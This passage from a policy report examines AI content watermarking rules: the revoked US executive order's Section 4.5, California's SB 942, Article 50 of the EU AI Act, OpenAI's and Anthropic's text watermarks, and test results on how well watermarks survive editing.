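It is unclear whether Commerce completed the guidance that clause (b) called for. The NIST survey covers many of the same topics, and Fábrega and colleagues classify it as guidance. But in its summary, NIST describes the survey as a review of existing methods, which was the task in clause (a).

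OMB's guidance to agencies under clause (c) probably never appeared. On the order's full schedule, it wasn't due until five months after Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the revocation ended the requirement to write it.

The revocation took tasks away from officials, and AI companies had no watermarking duty under Section 4.5 to begin with. In his replacement order, Trump then told agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" related work, as Nemecek and colleagues recount.

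NIST's survey outlasted the order. Fábrega and colleagues list the order as revoked but not the survey, and they use the survey's definition of content transparency in their own study. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks NIST to turn an existing program for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Like the survey, the guideline and benchmark would be advisory.

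### No federal duty, and many proposals

As of December 2026, no federal law appears to make AI companies watermark their output. Fábrega and colleagues examined ten bills in Congress from the period up to January 3, 2025, and none passed. One, the COPIED Act, would have required providers to attach provenance data to AI content and banned the removal of that data. Violators would have faced penalties under the Federal Trade Commission's rules on deceptive practices. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty either.

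The same survey shows how many different things a "watermarking bill" can be. Of its 43 legislative documents, 32 come from American states, ten from Congress and one from the European Union. Only seven became law. A single document can contain more than one of these provisions:

- 26 require people who use AI to disclose it, most often in political advertising.
- 14 require the providers of AI models to mark what their models produce.
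- 10 ask government agencies to develop standards.
- 7 forbid anyone to remove a mark.

Section 4.5 resembles the ten documents that call for standards from agencies. Fábrega and colleagues analyze the order separately because it is not legislation, but they too describe it as a set of directives to agencies. Of the seven enacted laws, Florida's SB 1680 is the most similar to Section 4.5, since it is the only one that calls for standards without requiring anyone to disclose anything.

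About a third of these documents proposed the rule that some people attributed to Biden. Two of the documents that put the duty on providers, California's SB 942 and the EU's AI Act, became law.

### California's SB 942

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but not text. These companies must put a "latent" disclosure in their output, which software can read but people don't readily notice. They must also let users add a visible label.

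Even this law doesn't strictly require a watermark. Fábrega and colleagues explain that the latent disclosure could be either an invisible watermark or metadata. The disclosure must include specific information, such as when the system made the content, and some invisible watermarks may not be able to hold it all, which would push companies toward metadata. But the law also requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," as far as technically feasible, and metadata is easy to lose.

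A company must also provide a public tool that checks for its marks, on a website and through an interface for other software. The law exempts services that offer only games, television, films or similar material that users did not create. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, so a popular image generator could owe a large sum if each unmarked picture counted separately.

The law was due to start on January 1, 2026. A second law, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, moved the start to August 2, 2026, to match the European date.

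### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

The European duty is broader. Under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a format that machines can read and recognize as AI-made. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the duty can cover narrow tools, such as one that only clones voices. Nemecek and colleagues add that the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to the marking duty.

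The EU amended the timetable shortly before the duty was to begin. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, as the law firm Cobalt reports. It left the general starting date alone but gave companies more time in two respects. The dates, according to Paul, Weiss, are now:

- August 2, 2026, for new systems
- December 2, 2026, for generative systems that were already on the market
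- February 2, 2027, for making different companies' watermark detectors work together

The duty has therefore covered both old and new systems since the start of December 2026. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Systems that only help with standard editing, such as spell-checkers, are exempt, as are those that don't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions.

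Article 50 has a separate duty for those who use AI systems. A business that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, and the provider's hidden mark isn't enough. For example, a transit company that uses a convincing AI picture of its own flooded station in an advertisement might need a visible label as well as the hidden mark.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies the law, and about 190 organizations had signed it by July 31, 2026. Signatories agree to use at least two kinds of mark on most output, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, which can't carry metadata, needs only one, and passages under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no watermark. Signatories must also offer a way to check content for their marks, in principle free of charge.

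Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show regulators that its own measures are adequate, and it can expect closer scrutiny. The code is much like the guidance that Commerce was supposed to write under clause (b), except that the code helps companies meet a legal duty.

### What the European duty changed

OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2024 but chose not to use it. On October 5, 2026, it announced it would mark text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the watermark as a response to the AI Act and stresses that the technology is at an early stage and has significant limitations.

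The change is limited to where the law applies, so someone using ChatGPT in Ohio would still get unmarked text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the watermark in the EU within weeks. Developers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in. Nemecek and colleagues describe the watermark as "EU-only or opt-in" and add that people must apply for access to the detector.

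In *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark text everywhere. It gave the European law as the reason and said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. American users of those models will therefore also receive watermarked text.

Anthropic's explanation also shows why text is hard to mark. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates for the next. After "The weather today was cold and," it might choose "overcast" or "grey," and normally a random number picks one. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices fits the pattern the key produces.

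This kind of watermark works only where the model could plausibly choose more than one next word. After "2 + 2 =" there is one right answer, so the watermark can't be added there. Short passages, factual statements and computer code have fewer places to put it. A detected watermark also can't show whether Claude wrote a passage or only edited it heavily.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) calls the moves "regulatory-driven," and the companies' own statements support that. This is good evidence that a binding rule can change what companies do with text, which the 2023 voluntary commitments left out. The evidence is weaker for images because OpenAI's already included both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to the company's account of its European work.

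### Whether standards should come before a mandate

The law has so far been less successful at making text watermarks hard to remove. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag roughly 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake. It catches 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

Nemecek and colleagues found that watermarks survived routine edits far more often in images and video than in text and audio. They took five watermarked samples of each type and made two edits to every sample. They paraphrased and summarized the text, changed the speed of the audio and video, compressed the images, and added noise to everything except the text. Detectors still found the watermark in 19 of 20 edited images and videos, but in only 1 of 20 edited texts and audio clips.

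Twenty samples is very few, and a larger test gave somewhat different results. With 500 marked samples for each method and recalibrated detectors, most of the audio watermarks survived added noise. After editing, detection was still well below 90 percent for text and audio, but above 90 percent for images and video. In another experiment, a second AI model paraphrased marked text, and detection dropped from 82 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. The text watermark in these tests was Google's SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method.

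These results are a reason to set standards before imposing a duty. California and the EU both require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, but neither has set a numerical threshold. A company could use a weak watermark and claim to comply, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. Nemecek and colleagues suggest a testable rule that detectors should find at least 90 percent of marked content after standard edits, while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of unmarked content. They argue that the benchmark has to come first because a law can't refer to one that doesn't exist. On that view, Section 4.5 sensibly began with a survey of the tools.

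But companies may not build or use better tools until they have to. Marking output can put users off, so a company that does it alone risks losing them to a competitor. Fábrega and colleagues expect companies to put other financial priorities first without outside pressure. A legal duty puts that pressure on all of them at once. It may also produce shared tools that no single firm would pay for, such as the compatible detectors that the EU requires by February 2027.

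The events of 2026 support this reply about the use of watermarks. It is too early to tell whether the duty will also improve them, since the European rule is only four months old. The evidence so far seems to favor different rules for different media. A strict standard looks achievable now for images and video, but companies can't yet meet the same standard for text.
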